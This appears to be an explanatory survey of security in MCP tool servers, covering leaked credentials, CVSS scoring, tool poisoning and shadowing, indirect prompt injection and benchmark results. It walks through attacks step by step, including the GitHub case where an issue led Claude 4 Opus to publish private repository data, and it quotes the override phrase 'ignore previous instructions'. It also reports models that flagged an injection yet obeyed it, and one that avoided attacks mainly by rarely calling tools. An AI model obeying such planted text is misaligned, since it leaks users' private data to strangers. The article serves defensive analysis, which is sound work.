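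The remedies are also much older than AI agents. OWASP's ASVS and the CWE catalogue cover all six weaknesses. Both are less complete for tools meant to run any command, such as MoviePilot's. Sun and colleagues excluded such tools from their search. An ordinary checklist can still include a step for the operator to limit the tool's privileges.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* starts from the premise that code patches are slow and often incomplete, as with Markdownify. It presents SpellSmith, a system that instead adds safety guidance to each tool's description and has the model review its own calls. In tests built on 792 malicious prompts, 0.13% of attacks succeeded.

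That is a strong result, and such guidance could protect users while they wait for a patch. The unsafe line of code still needs fixing, though, because the tests assume that the attacker has to go through the model. An attacker who calls the tool directly can ignore its description, and a different model might follow the guidance less reliably.

### The trusted model and the valid string

Two assumptions can lead a developer to omit these checks even after reading the right checklist.

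Syed describes servers that treat the model as a trusted caller and expect arguments to come from an authorised host that has already vetted them. But an authorised host may still pass on an argument that came from a stranger's web page. Ananto and colleagues wrote text in the format of a tool call and asked a model to repeat it exactly. The application around the model treated the repeated text as a real call and ran it with their arguments. This worked in all six agent frameworks they tested, including LangGraph and AutoGen.

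Models sometimes refuse a suspicious argument or rewrite it. When this happened to Sun and colleagues, their system revised the prompt until the argument reached the tool intact or the attempts ran out. An attacker can do the same, so the server still needs to check the arguments itself.

The flaw in `read_note` disproves the other assumption, that an argument is safe if it matches the schema, because a hostile path is still valid text. Stricter parsing may not be enough. For example, mcp-remote parsed the login address as a URL, which blocked some versions of the attack but let another through.

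A narrower schema does help when the valid values are known in advance. If `export_note` offers three formats, the schema can list them and exclude everything else. This works only if the server enforces the schema, and some of the servers in Padilla's scan apparently didn't. No schema can determine where a link in a file path leads or which machine a domain name will point to a second later. Only the code that opens the file or makes the connection can check that.

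### Do severity scores count an attack through text?

mcp-server-git usually runs on a user's own machine and takes calls only from the local client. A scorer could reasonably have decided that an attacker needs access to that machine. GitHub, which scored CVE-2025-68144, instead marked it as reachable over a network, presumably because hostile text can reach the model from a web page or a project file. So the score does recognise that an outsider can get to a local tool.

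Scorers still disagree about the rest. In September 2026, VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* described almost the same flaw in an unrelated Git server, which OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) also records. Under CVSS 4.0, the two assessments differ like this:

| | mcp-server-git | git-mcp-server |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable over a network | Yes | Yes |
| Part played by the user | Passive | None |
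| Where the harm falls | Other systems | The server itself |
| Score | 6.3, medium | 8.7, high |

"Passive" means that the user only has to use the software normally, for example by asking an assistant to read a page, so it fits an attack through text well. "None" fits a server that the attacker can call directly.

It is harder to say where the harm falls when a tool overwrites a file on the machine it runs on. GitHub again placed all of the harm from the missing repository check outside the server, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives that flaw a score of 6.4. Scores also depend on the version of the scoring system. The Hacker News (2026) lists the `git_init` flaw at 8.8 under version 3 and 6.5 under version 4. He et al. rate all three flaws in mcp-server-git as critical, which is higher than any of these scores.

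None of the scores reflects how often a model would comply with the attack. Both Git assessments rate the attack's complexity as low, which in CVSS means an attacker can expect it to work repeatedly, but a model might refuse the first attempt and comply with the second. The base score also doesn't account for whether the user has to approve each call, or whether the agent ever reads text from strangers. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own circumstances. For example, a Git server that handles only the company's own code may deserve a lower score than an identical one whose agent also reads public bug reports.

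## How do tool servers expose secrets?

An attacker had to exploit missing path checks to read a user's login keys through Anthropic's Git server. Many tool servers expose keys without such an attack. For example, a developer may publish a key along with the code, or a tool may return one in an error message.

Tool servers hold secrets because they usually act on another service. The notes server might need a password for the company's database and a token for its calendar. The model needs neither, since it only names a tool and the server adds the credential when it contacts the database or calendar. If the server is well designed, its own credentials never reach the model.

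### Where the keys are kept

The credential for a local server usually starts in the host's configuration file. The host passes it to the server as an environment variable or a command-line argument. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how every account on a Mac could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Restricting the file to its owner keeps out other accounts, but not a malicious program that the owner runs, because that program has the owner's rights. Trail of Bits recommends keeping credentials in the operating system's credential store, which encrypts them.

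Some users also type keys into the chat so that the model can pass them to a server. The host may then save the key with the conversation. Trail of Bits found that the coding assistants Cursor and Windsurf stored conversations where any account on the computer could read them. A community-made server for the design tool Figma accepted its token through a tool call and saved it in a file that every account could read and, on some systems, change. An attacker who can change that file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and Anna's next designs would go to that account.

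Companies that host tool servers store many customers' keys in one place. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Smithery, a popular registry that also hosts servers. The flaw exposed a token with far too many permissions that gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers and the keys of thousands of customers.

Secrets can leave the notes server in several ways that CWE already covers:

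| Weakness | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | The published code contains the database password | Load the password at start-up and revoke the published one |
| Plain-text storage (CWE-312) | The calendar token sits unencrypted in a settings file | Use the operating system's credential store |
| Secrets in logs (CWE-532) | The server logs whole requests, including the token | Log only selected fields |
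| Revealing error messages (CWE-209) | A failed connection returns the database address with its password | Return a general error and keep the details out of the reply |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | A tool that looks up a user's time zone returns all their settings, including a mail password | Return only the time zone |

MITRE discourages CWE-200 as a label because it describes the result of a mistake and fits almost any leak. CWE-201, which covers sensitive information in data that a program sends, is more useful for the last example.

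### The default secret in Arcade MCP

Arcade MCP is a framework for building and running tool servers. Its web server checked callers' tokens with a secret key. Each token contains a statement, such as who the caller is, and a signature computed from the statement and the key, so anyone with the key can sign any statement.

Arcade's default key was "dev". According to *CVE-2025-66454 Detail* (2025), a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, the server did not check or replace this default during a normal start. An attacker could sign a token with "dev", list the server's tools and run them. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66454* (2025) adds that anyone who followed the official quick-start guide was exposed unless they had set their own key.

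A reviewer who checked only whether the server required a token would have passed it. It is also worth checking whether two fresh installations share a key. A server can avoid a shared key by generating a random one or by not starting until the operator supplies one.

Arcade MCP is the one case of hard-coded credentials in the collection by He and colleagues. NVD lists version 1.5.4 of Arcade MCP as the fix, while GitLab lists version 1.9.1 of the package `arcade-mcp-server`, so users need to check which package they have. NVD classifies the flaw as CWE-798 and CWE-321 (hard-coded cryptographic keys). GitLab uses CWE-284 (improper access control), which is so broad that a developer could look for a missing check when the check was there.

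### When a secret enters the model's context

Suppose the notes database is down when Anna asks for note 41. The database library raises an error containing the full connection address, including the password, and the server returns that error as the tool's result.

1. The host adds the error to the model's context. If the model runs remotely, the password has now left the company.
2. The model explains the problem to Anna and may quote the address.
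3. The host saves the conversation. If the assistant has a long-term memory, it may save the address there too.
4. Anna asks the assistant to report the fault. The model copies the error into a call to an issue tracker, which may be public.

The password leaked without an attack, although prompt injection could produce the same outcome. The notes server did not itself send the password to an outside address. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional scanner can miss such a leak because the server's code contains no outbound request.

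CWE-209 describes the notes server's mistake well, but not how the password got from one server's result into another server's argument. CWE-200 applies when information reaches someone unauthorised, but the first recipients, Anna's own host and model, were authorised. The unauthorised readers came later, through an issue tracker whose code may be faultless. CWE-532 could cover the saved conversation, but the host keeps it, so a review of the notes server wouldn't include it. OWASP's draft list for MCP does include secrets in model memory and protocol logs.

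The usual advice on error messages also needs some adjustment for tool servers. A web page can show "something went wrong", but a model needs enough detail to correct a bad argument. The notes server can return an error explaining that note numbers must be positive. The error doesn't need to include the database address, because the model can't repair the database.

Servers can also expose secrets less directly, through logs. MCP lets servers send log messages to the client, though Model Context Protocol's *Logging* marks this feature as deprecated since July 2026. MCP forbids credentials in these messages but can't detect violations. It now recommends that local servers log to standard error, a text channel separate from the one that carries tool results. A host doesn't have to show that text to the model.

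Agent skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent runs itself, don't have this separation. The agent typically runs a script through a shell, and whatever the script prints enters the agent's context. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, ran suspicious skills with fake credentials and tracked where the credentials went. Of the 1,371 issues they attributed to careless developers, 1,007 involved printed or logged output. They started their classification from CWE-798 and CWE-200 and had to add patterns specific to agents.

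That 73.5% is a share of the issues found, which came from 352 of the 17,022 skills sampled, or about 2%. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, found even fewer affected skills in another registry. They reviewed 433 flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 22 printed a real secret. From a sample of the less obvious cases, they estimated about 125 more among 48,682 skills. They read the code without running it, so they would have missed some secrets that appear only at run time.

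### How often do tool servers leak keys?

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines how servers authenticate to the services behind them. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for AI agents. The study used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, about 30% of which did not contain a real server. About 53% of servers used long-lived API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Servers read 79% of API keys from environment variables.

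These figures are based on the instructions in the documentation, which may differ from what the code supports. The model also couldn't identify the type of credential for 26.4% of servers. Still, the gap between 53% and 8.5% is probably too wide for classification errors to explain. A permanent key makes any leak more serious, though it isn't a leak in itself.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, scans public code changes on GitHub. In 2025 it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may also have worked, since GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret. It partly blames setup guides that tell users to write keys directly into the configuration file. These counts don't show what share of MCP users have published a key.

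Insecure handling of secrets appears to be much rarer in the servers' own source code. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found it in 99 (0.69%). In a hand-checked sample, only 16 of 42 findings were real, which lowers the estimate to 0.26%. One person did all the checking, and the scanner read at most 40 files per project, so the true figure could be somewhat higher. A server can pass this scan even if its users publish their keys in configuration files.

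Some published servers contain working keys. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a spreadsheet server with a key for Google's Gemini model in its code. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense.

Yan and colleagues report a far higher rate than Kraishan. Their analysis program flagged 1,317 of 10,655 servers, or 12.4%, but its rules cover more than leaked keys:

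| What the program detected | Servers |
|---|---|
| Credentials printed or logged | 1,110 |
| Personal data printed or logged | 628 |
| Hard-coded secrets | 293 |
| Sensitive values in web requests or tool results | 43 |
| Reading of sensitive files | 18 |
| Contents of sensitive files in web requests or tool results | 10 |

A server can appear in several rows. Although the paper emphasises leaks into the model's context, the two rows that include tool results cover at most 53 servers, about 0.5% of the total. That count also includes web requests that may be harmless. One of the paper's examples is a server that sends its Brave Search key in a request header, which is how clients normally identify themselves to such a service.

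Yan and colleagues manually confirmed leaks in 192 of 200 flagged servers, but that precision depends on their broad definition of a leak. Their program also can't recognise a secret that arrives as ordinary data. If Anna once pasted a password into note 41, `read_note` will return it, and nothing in the server's code distinguishes that note from the others.

### Remedies and their limits

Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions reduce the damage from a leak. A thief can do much less with a token that can only read notes and expires in an hour than with a permanent database password. However, some services don't offer such tokens, and a server that uses them often also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones. One of the skills that Chen and colleagues examined printed both kinds of token, so an attacker could have kept renewing the access.

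Some tokens work only if the caller can prove it holds a matching cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without that key. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that this proof doesn't establish that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose.

Keeping keys in a vault removes them from configuration files. Astrix offers a wrapper that fetches a key from a vault when the server starts and places it in an environment variable, so users can't accidentally publish it with their settings. The running server still has the key in its environment, and a tool that lists environment variables would return it, contrary to Skverer's claim that the wrapper leaves no exposed secrets on the machine. Skverer acknowledges that the wrapper doesn't narrow the key's permissions or shorten its lifetime.

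A broker is a separate program that holds the key and makes the authenticated request itself. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent asks the broker for one of a limited set of actions and never receives the key. The paper describes a prototype that works with MCP and a plan for testing it against prompt injection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a similar commercial product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code completed a request without holding a reusable key, and unrelated addresses did not receive one. The researchers ran the test in their own account with services they had configured, so it is only modest evidence about other installations.

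A tool server that doesn't share its database password with the agent already provides much of the protection a broker would. A separate broker helps most when the agent can also read files or run commands on the same machine, where it could otherwise find the password. The broker doesn't prevent misuse of the connection, because it will also make requests caused by prompt injection unless a separate rule or a person stops them. The service's reply may also contain secrets.

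Filters can remove secrets from tool results and logs before they leave the server. They work best on keys with a recognisable format. In GitGuardian's data for all of public GitHub, detectors for particular services found 55.4% of leaked secrets, and the rest required generic tests, such as how random the text looks. Both kinds of filter would probably miss Arcade's "dev". Building each result from a short list of permitted fields is more reliable, but it doesn't work for free text like Anna's note.

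A reviewer can test for leaks by putting a fake key with a unique marker wherever the server expects a real one, calling every tool with both valid and invalid arguments, and searching the results and logs for the marker. Chen and colleagues used a very similar method. The test finds only the leaks those calls trigger, and a simple search won't find a key the server has encoded.

Once a real key has leaked, deleting it from the code isn't enough. Chen and colleagues found that keys removed from the original projects were still present in more than 50 independent copies. GitGuardian retested secrets of all kinds that had worked in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. The owner has to revoke the key at the service that issued it, which also disables copies the owner may never find, such as those in transcripts or other servers' logs.

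## What do the classifications make of instructions hidden in tool descriptions and results?

A tool server puts text into the model's context through its tool definitions and results. The database password in Anna's error message got there through a result. An attacker's instructions can get there the same way, even if the code that delivers them has no mistakes.

Suppose Anna connects a weather server to her assistant, alongside the notes server and a mail server. The weather server's author has added a sentence to its tool's description telling the model to read Anna's settings file and include the contents in its next call. This attack, called tool poisoning, can work even if Anna never asks about the weather, because the host adds every tool's description to the context before she asks for anything.

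A tool's description can also affect how the model uses other servers. The weather tool's description might tell the model to add a certain address to every email. When Anna next asks for an email, the model includes that address in its call to the legitimate mail server, even though the weather tool never runs. Researchers often call this tool shadowing. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes an attack system, MCP-ITP, that steers a legitimate, highly privileged tool without the model having to call the poisoned one.

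Indirect prompt injection through a tool result, as with the March budget note, doesn't require a malicious server, because a non-malicious tool can fetch text written by an untrusted third party.

Users have few chances to notice hidden instructions. According to Rashidi, a typical client shows a server's tools once, for approval, and then sends their definitions to the model on every turn. What the user approves can differ from what the model reads. The assistant's answer may not reveal an injected tool result either. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that this depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's.

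| | Tool poisoning | Interference with another server | Injection through a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text | The server's author, or someone who has taken over the server | The author of a different server from the one that acts | Anyone who can write to a source that the tool reads |
| When the model reads it | Before the task and on every later turn | Before the task and on every later turn | After the tool returns |
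| What the user sees | An approval screen, perhaps without the full description | An apparently normal call to a trusted server | Perhaps only the final answer |
| Who could repair it | The host, its software framework or the model's developer | The host, which has both servers' definitions | The host or the model's developer; the server can only return less text |

Reporting a flaw to the developer works when the flaw is a missing path check, but not when the developer deliberately put malicious instructions in a tool description.

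### Why a sentence has no safe form

CWE-1427 attributes prompt injection to improper neutralisation, which implies that input can be properly neutralised. This is possible in SQL, because a parameterised query keeps values separate from the command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no equivalent. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark part of that sequence as data, or train the model to ignore instructions in that part. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither separates data from instructions the way a parameterised query does.

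For this reason, David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. MITRE makes a version of it in CWE-1426, and a developer who takes it literally may look for a complete fix that doesn't exist.

In CWE-1427, MITRE rates sanitising input as highly effective, provided that no misleading or dangerous characters get through. But MITRE also notes there that a model often cannot tell malicious prompt text from other text. A filter can remove markup that imitates the start of a new message, but a polite request to forward a file has no suspicious characters to remove. The "high" rating is reasonable for input with a fixed format, such as a CWE number, but much too high for the output of a tool that returns web pages.

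The frootai server, which Padilla tested, fits CWE-1427 about as closely as a tool server can. It inserted a tool argument directly into its own system prompt, so a caller could use a separator line to start what looked like a new section of instructions. The patch escapes such separators to keep the argument from imitating the prompt's structure, but an ordinary sentence in the argument could still influence the model.

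Tool descriptions are also hard to filter because they are meant to instruct the model. The notes server's description might reasonably include an instruction to use `read_note` for one note and a search tool for several. The weather server's sentence about Anna's settings file has the same grammatical form. It is malicious because it concerns something outside the weather tool's job, and a filter can't detect that from the sentence's form. Removing every instruction would leave the model unable to use the tools properly.

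Tool results can contain legitimate requests too. If Anna asks her assistant to deal with her mail and Ben has emailed to ask for the March budget, she may want the assistant to send it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating data from instructions misses attacks and interferes with appropriate behaviour. They use contextual integrity, a privacy theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, while a defender who tightens the norms will block legitimate flows. They present this as the outline of an impossibility argument, not a proof, but it does explain why better filters still face the same trade-off.

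*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can mislead an agent with false data alone, even if the agent perfectly separates instructions from data. For example, a web page might contain a forged line that makes a stranger's comment look like one from the user's manager. The page contains no instructions, but the agent may act on the comment because of its supposed author. The researchers found such flaws in browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, and in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, where attackers could run code.

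### Four other labels that nearly fit

If CWE-1427 promises too much, an analyst might try one of its neighbours:

| Entry | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426, improper validation of model output | A host that doesn't check the model's calls against its own policy | A harmful call that the policy allows |
| CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity | A description that someone altered in transit | An authentic description by a malicious author |
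| CWE-441, confused deputy | A trusted program acting for an outsider as if for its user | A call that combines text from several sources |
| CWE-829, functionality from an untrusted source | Installing a malicious server's code | Hostile text, which isn't executable code |

CWE-1426 places the failure in the host, where someone can address it. It also rightly advises that model output should operate without privileges because it can't be trusted. But a privilege check would have allowed the unwanted call to `delete_note`, because Anna had permission to make it.

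MITRE's CWE-345, *Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity*, covers products that accept invalid data because they didn't verify its origin or authenticity. A digital signature would solve that problem for tool descriptions, but the poisoned description would still pass the check because it really came from the weather server. The entry better fits the forged comment, where the assistant treats a stranger's text as the manager's.

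One example in MITRE's *CWE-829*, a login page with a weather widget, resembles Anna's situation. If an attacker changes the widget's script, it can send visitors' passwords elsewhere. The browser executes that script as code, whereas the model reads a tool description as text and may or may not follow it. One remedy in the entry is a sandbox, which would confine a local weather server's process but wouldn't stop its tool description from reaching the model.

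The closest match is probably the confused deputy, MITRE's *CWE-441*, which applies when a program passes on a request without preserving its original source, so that the request appears to come from the program itself. The remedy is to forward the identity of whoever started the request. In MITRE's hardware example, one chip component asks another to fetch data that the first isn't allowed to read, and forwarding the first component's identity is enough to block the transfer. An agent's call rarely has such a clear origin. The user's request, three servers' descriptions and a web page may all have contributed to it, and the model doesn't keep a reliable record of which text produced which argument in the call.

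MITRE also acknowledges that most vulnerabilities could count as confused deputies, since even a program with a path traversal flaw already has permission to open the files. The label is therefore accurate but too broad to give a developer much guidance.

Researchers haven't settled on a label either. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) divides these attacks into 25 classes and assigns each a CWE number. Eleven classes have CWE-74, the general entry for injection, three have CWE-441, and none has CWE-1427. Two classes that involve manipulation over several turns or sessions have CWE-1321, which is actually about a flaw in how programs handle JavaScript objects.

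MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* offers a reasonable answer to the complaint about neutralisation, because it treats a weakness as insecure behaviour, whatever its cause. On this view, CWE-1427 can apply even if no reliable fix exists. It describes a product that lets outside text direct its model, and a buyer can test for that. Many older weaknesses also had names before developers had dependable defences against them.

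This is a good argument for keeping the entry, though not for the word "neutralisation" or the "high" rating. It also complicates vulnerability records, because if the behaviour comes from the model, a product can become much safer or more dangerous when its operator switches models, even if its version number stays the same.

### How often do models follow hidden instructions?

Shaikh and Montaruli measured how much the choice of model matters. In July 2026, they connected each of 18 models to a legitimate server, which had tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They used 45 attack scenarios, most of which relied on poisoned tool descriptions. A shared folder contained a planted secret, and the user's request was always harmless. They ran the tests with each of 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and once without a framework, for 9,720 combinations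 of model, scenario and setup.

An attack usually counted as successful if the model made a tool call that contained the attacker's address, or if the attacker's web server received a request. Reading the planted secret could also count. Of the 9,215 combinations with a usable result, 2,113 (22.9%) were successful attacks. The rates for individual models varied enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks |
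|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's web server in 255 combinations, or 2.8% of those with a usable result. That figure probably understates the danger, because in another 1,067 combinations the model called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. In a real attack, the attacker would have the arguments of that call.

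A model may warn about an injected instruction and still follow it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

Framework choice mattered much less on average. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, and 14 of the scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because its executor rarely completed the outgoing calls. The model still produced the malicious calls, so a developer who connected AG2's tools differently could lose that protection.

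There are two reasons for caution about the low rates for the best models. The scenarios came from published techniques, so models may have seen similar attacks in training, and a real attacker can write new ones. Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the full set twice, and although the overall rate barely changed, 6.5% of combinations got a different verdict. An attack that fails once may therefore succeed on a second attempt.

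Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models completed ordinary tasks, and a model that rarely uses tools will look secure. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reports that no attack through tool results succeeded against Claude Haiku, partly because it was cautious about calling tools at all. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, which used different attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 12.5% of the time.

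Scoring mistakes can distort such results even more. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scorer that counted every use of the attacker's target tool as a success, whatever the arguments. It reported a success rate of 21.7%, but checking the arguments gave 1.2%. In another case, a model with a reported rate of 62.8% had followed none of the injected instructions, although it had read them in 41 of 43 attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli checked arguments and server logs and reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, so their figures are less vulnerable to this problem.

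### What the older benchmarks found

The security company Invariant Labs gave tool poisoning its name in April 2025. An early benchmark, MCPTox, tested 20 agent setups with 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), most setups did badly, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. That pattern no longer holds in general. Anthropic's newest models in the July tests failed less than 2% of the time, although Mistral Large 3 did worse than the older Mistral Large 2.

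MCPSecBench, first released in August 2025, covers 17 types of attack. For its February 2026 revision, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and the coding assistant Cursor. They then added two defences, MCIP, which its developers built for MCP, and FAN, which they built for AI agents in general. Adding up the three platforms gives these successes out of 45 attempts:

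| Attack | No defence | With MCIP | With FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 45 | 43 | 45 |
| Tool shadowing | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Every tool poisoning attempt worked without a defence, and neither defence helped much, which is unsurprising for FAN because it isn't designed to cover tool poisoning. FAN stopped every indirect injection, but many would have failed anyway. On OpenAI, all 15 failed even without a defence, and the model didn't refuse any of them. Yang and colleagues classify such failures as technical errors, so the 0% success rate isn't evidence that the model resisted.

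MCIP also appeared to make tool shadowing worse, mainly on OpenAI, where successful attacks rose from 8 to 13 out of 15 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain part of the increase. Across the 11 attack types used to test the defences, MCIP stopped an average of 17.9% of attacks and FAN stopped 28.9%. MCIP raised the cost of a round of testing on Cursor from $0.11 to $0.46.

None of these experiments shows how many public servers contain malicious descriptions. Padilla's scan flagged 47 of 414 servers for tool poisoning, but part of the detection looks for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That check would flag a server that quotes such a phrase in a warning and miss an attack worded differently. Padilla also tested whether a tool definition hidden in an argument reappeared in a later response, which could happen if a harmless tool repeats its input. The 47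 servers are therefore candidates for review, and the scan could have missed other poisoned servers.

### What filters miss, and who should run them

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that checks tool descriptions before the model reads them. It looks for encoded text, phrases that resemble instructions, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. The scanner missed 25 of the 45 attack scenarios (56%). In some of these, the instruction was in a tool's result, while in others it was presented as a company policy or written in another language.

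The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. Six merely mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for a certain kind of file. A looser rule would flag fewer of these but miss more attacks. Reviewers can still use such a scanner to choose which descriptions to read first, provided they read the server's `tools/list` response and don't rely on the approval screen.

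Filters for tool results have similar limits. In Rashidi's tests, sanitising only the first tool result would have covered 67% of successful injections, so a third would still have succeeded even if the sanitising worked perfectly. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. Adding protective instructions to the prompt isn't dependable either. *Weighing the Envelope* describes an experiment by Singh and Mittal in which the same prompt change could have opposite effects on different models.

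It is also unclear who should run the filters. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning and related problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of an official MCP developer kit said the host's review of tool calls should protect against changed definitions. LangChain, whose framework passes descriptions to the model unchanged, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control the server, and that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company deepset took a similar position on its Haystack framework, but promised to clarify its documentation.

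Microsoft's argument is fairly convincing for local servers. A malicious program running on Anna's laptop with her permissions can read her settings file without using a model. But a remote weather server has no direct access to that file, so a poisoned description could give its author access they didn't already have. The frameworks treat both kinds of server alike. Since a CVE record has to name an affected product, a flaw that every supplier assigns to someone else may never get a record.

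### Limiting what a misled model can do

Because no filter catches every hostile instruction, David C recommends focusing on conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do even if the model follows one. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports that researchers have also converged on enforcing rules outside the model, after it proposes a tool call and before the call runs. For example, a host could refuse to send email to any address that Anna hasn't approved, regardless of what text led the model to use it.

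David C cites a broader rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Once Anna's assistant opened a stranger's web page, the host would withdraw `delete_note` and the mail tool. A hostile page could still make the summary wrong, but it couldn't get note 41 deleted. The drawback is that Anna could no longer ask the assistant to read a page and email her the summary as a single task.

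The rule is stricter for tool descriptions because the model reads them before the first request. The whole conversation would have only the privileges that Anna is willing to give the weather server's author. If she doesn't trust that author with her notes and mail, she would have to use the weather server in a separate conversation that has no access to them.

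## How can harm arise when each tool passes its own check?

Anna's assistant would still be unsafe without the weather server. Suppose she keeps only the notes server, a mail server and a browser server that fetches web pages, all bug-free and written by authors she trusts. She asks for a summary of a page, and a stranger's comment on it leads the model to read note 41 and mail it to an outside address. Each step correctly passes its own check, because the browser server may fetch public pages and Anna may read her own note and send mail, but together the steps give the stranger her note.

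Willison's blog post *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. A single server can supply all three, as it did in the case Willison describes. A tool that fetches web pages can supply the last two, because it can bring in a stranger's text and the address it requests can contain the text of a note.

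### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its official MCP server lets an agent read repositories, read issues (the bug reports and requests that people file) and open pull requests, which propose changes to a project. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May that year, describes how two researchers used it to extract private data from a demonstration account. The account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private ones. The attack went like this:

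1. The researchers filed an issue on the Pacman repository, as any GitHub user could. It complained that the game's author deserved more recognition, and contained a request to read the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.
2. The account's owner asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The model reached the malicious issue and treated the request as part of its task.
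4. It read the private repositories through the same server.
5. It put what it found in a pull request on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the server works with the user's account, so it could open the private repositories. No step broke GitHub's access rules, since outsiders may file issues on a public project and owners may read their own repositories and open pull requests.

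Newer models resist such requests much better than Claude 4 Opus did, but the best ones in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests still failed occasionally.

### What could GitHub patch?

Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub server, but also writes that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem with a patch. The second statement is mostly right, although GitHub has since made this particular attack harder. Several parties could have interrupted it:

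| Who | Change | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Withhold text by people who can't change the project's code | Instructions from a web page or another server |
| GitHub | Block passwords and keys in calls that involve public repositories | Private information that isn't a credential |
| The host's operator | Allow one repository per session | A leak through a different server, such as mail |
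| The user | Use a token that covers only the public repository | Private data that other servers can reach |
| The model's developer | Train the model to ignore such requests | The attacks that still succeed |

In August, GitHub (2025) introduced the check for credentials, which would not have detected a salary or a plan to emigrate. In December, GitHub (2025) described a filter that removes hidden text by default, and a "lockdown mode" that shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code). The filter does not stop a request written in visible text. Lockdown mode would have hidden the researchers' issue from the model, but it would also have hidden legitimate bug reports from outsiders, which are much of the reason to read a public project's issues.

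Lockdown mode also had an ordinary authorisation flaw. According to Aikido, a security company, it could wrongly identify an outsider as having push access and let their text through. Version 1.0.3 of the server fixed this.

Invariant Labs proposed the limit of one repository per session and sells software that enforces it. The rule compares the repository calls in a session and blocks any call to a second repository, so it would have blocked step 4. It would also prevent a developer from having the agent update a public library to suit a private application.

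### Chains inside a single server

Zha and colleagues looked for harmful combinations of tools within one server. In their main example, `execute_command` runs shell commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the name of the command that deletes files. A second tool, `write_file`, saves text to disk. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script that contains the forbidden command, then ask `execute_command` to run the script. The request passes because `execute_command` checks only the text of the request, which contains nothing forbidden.

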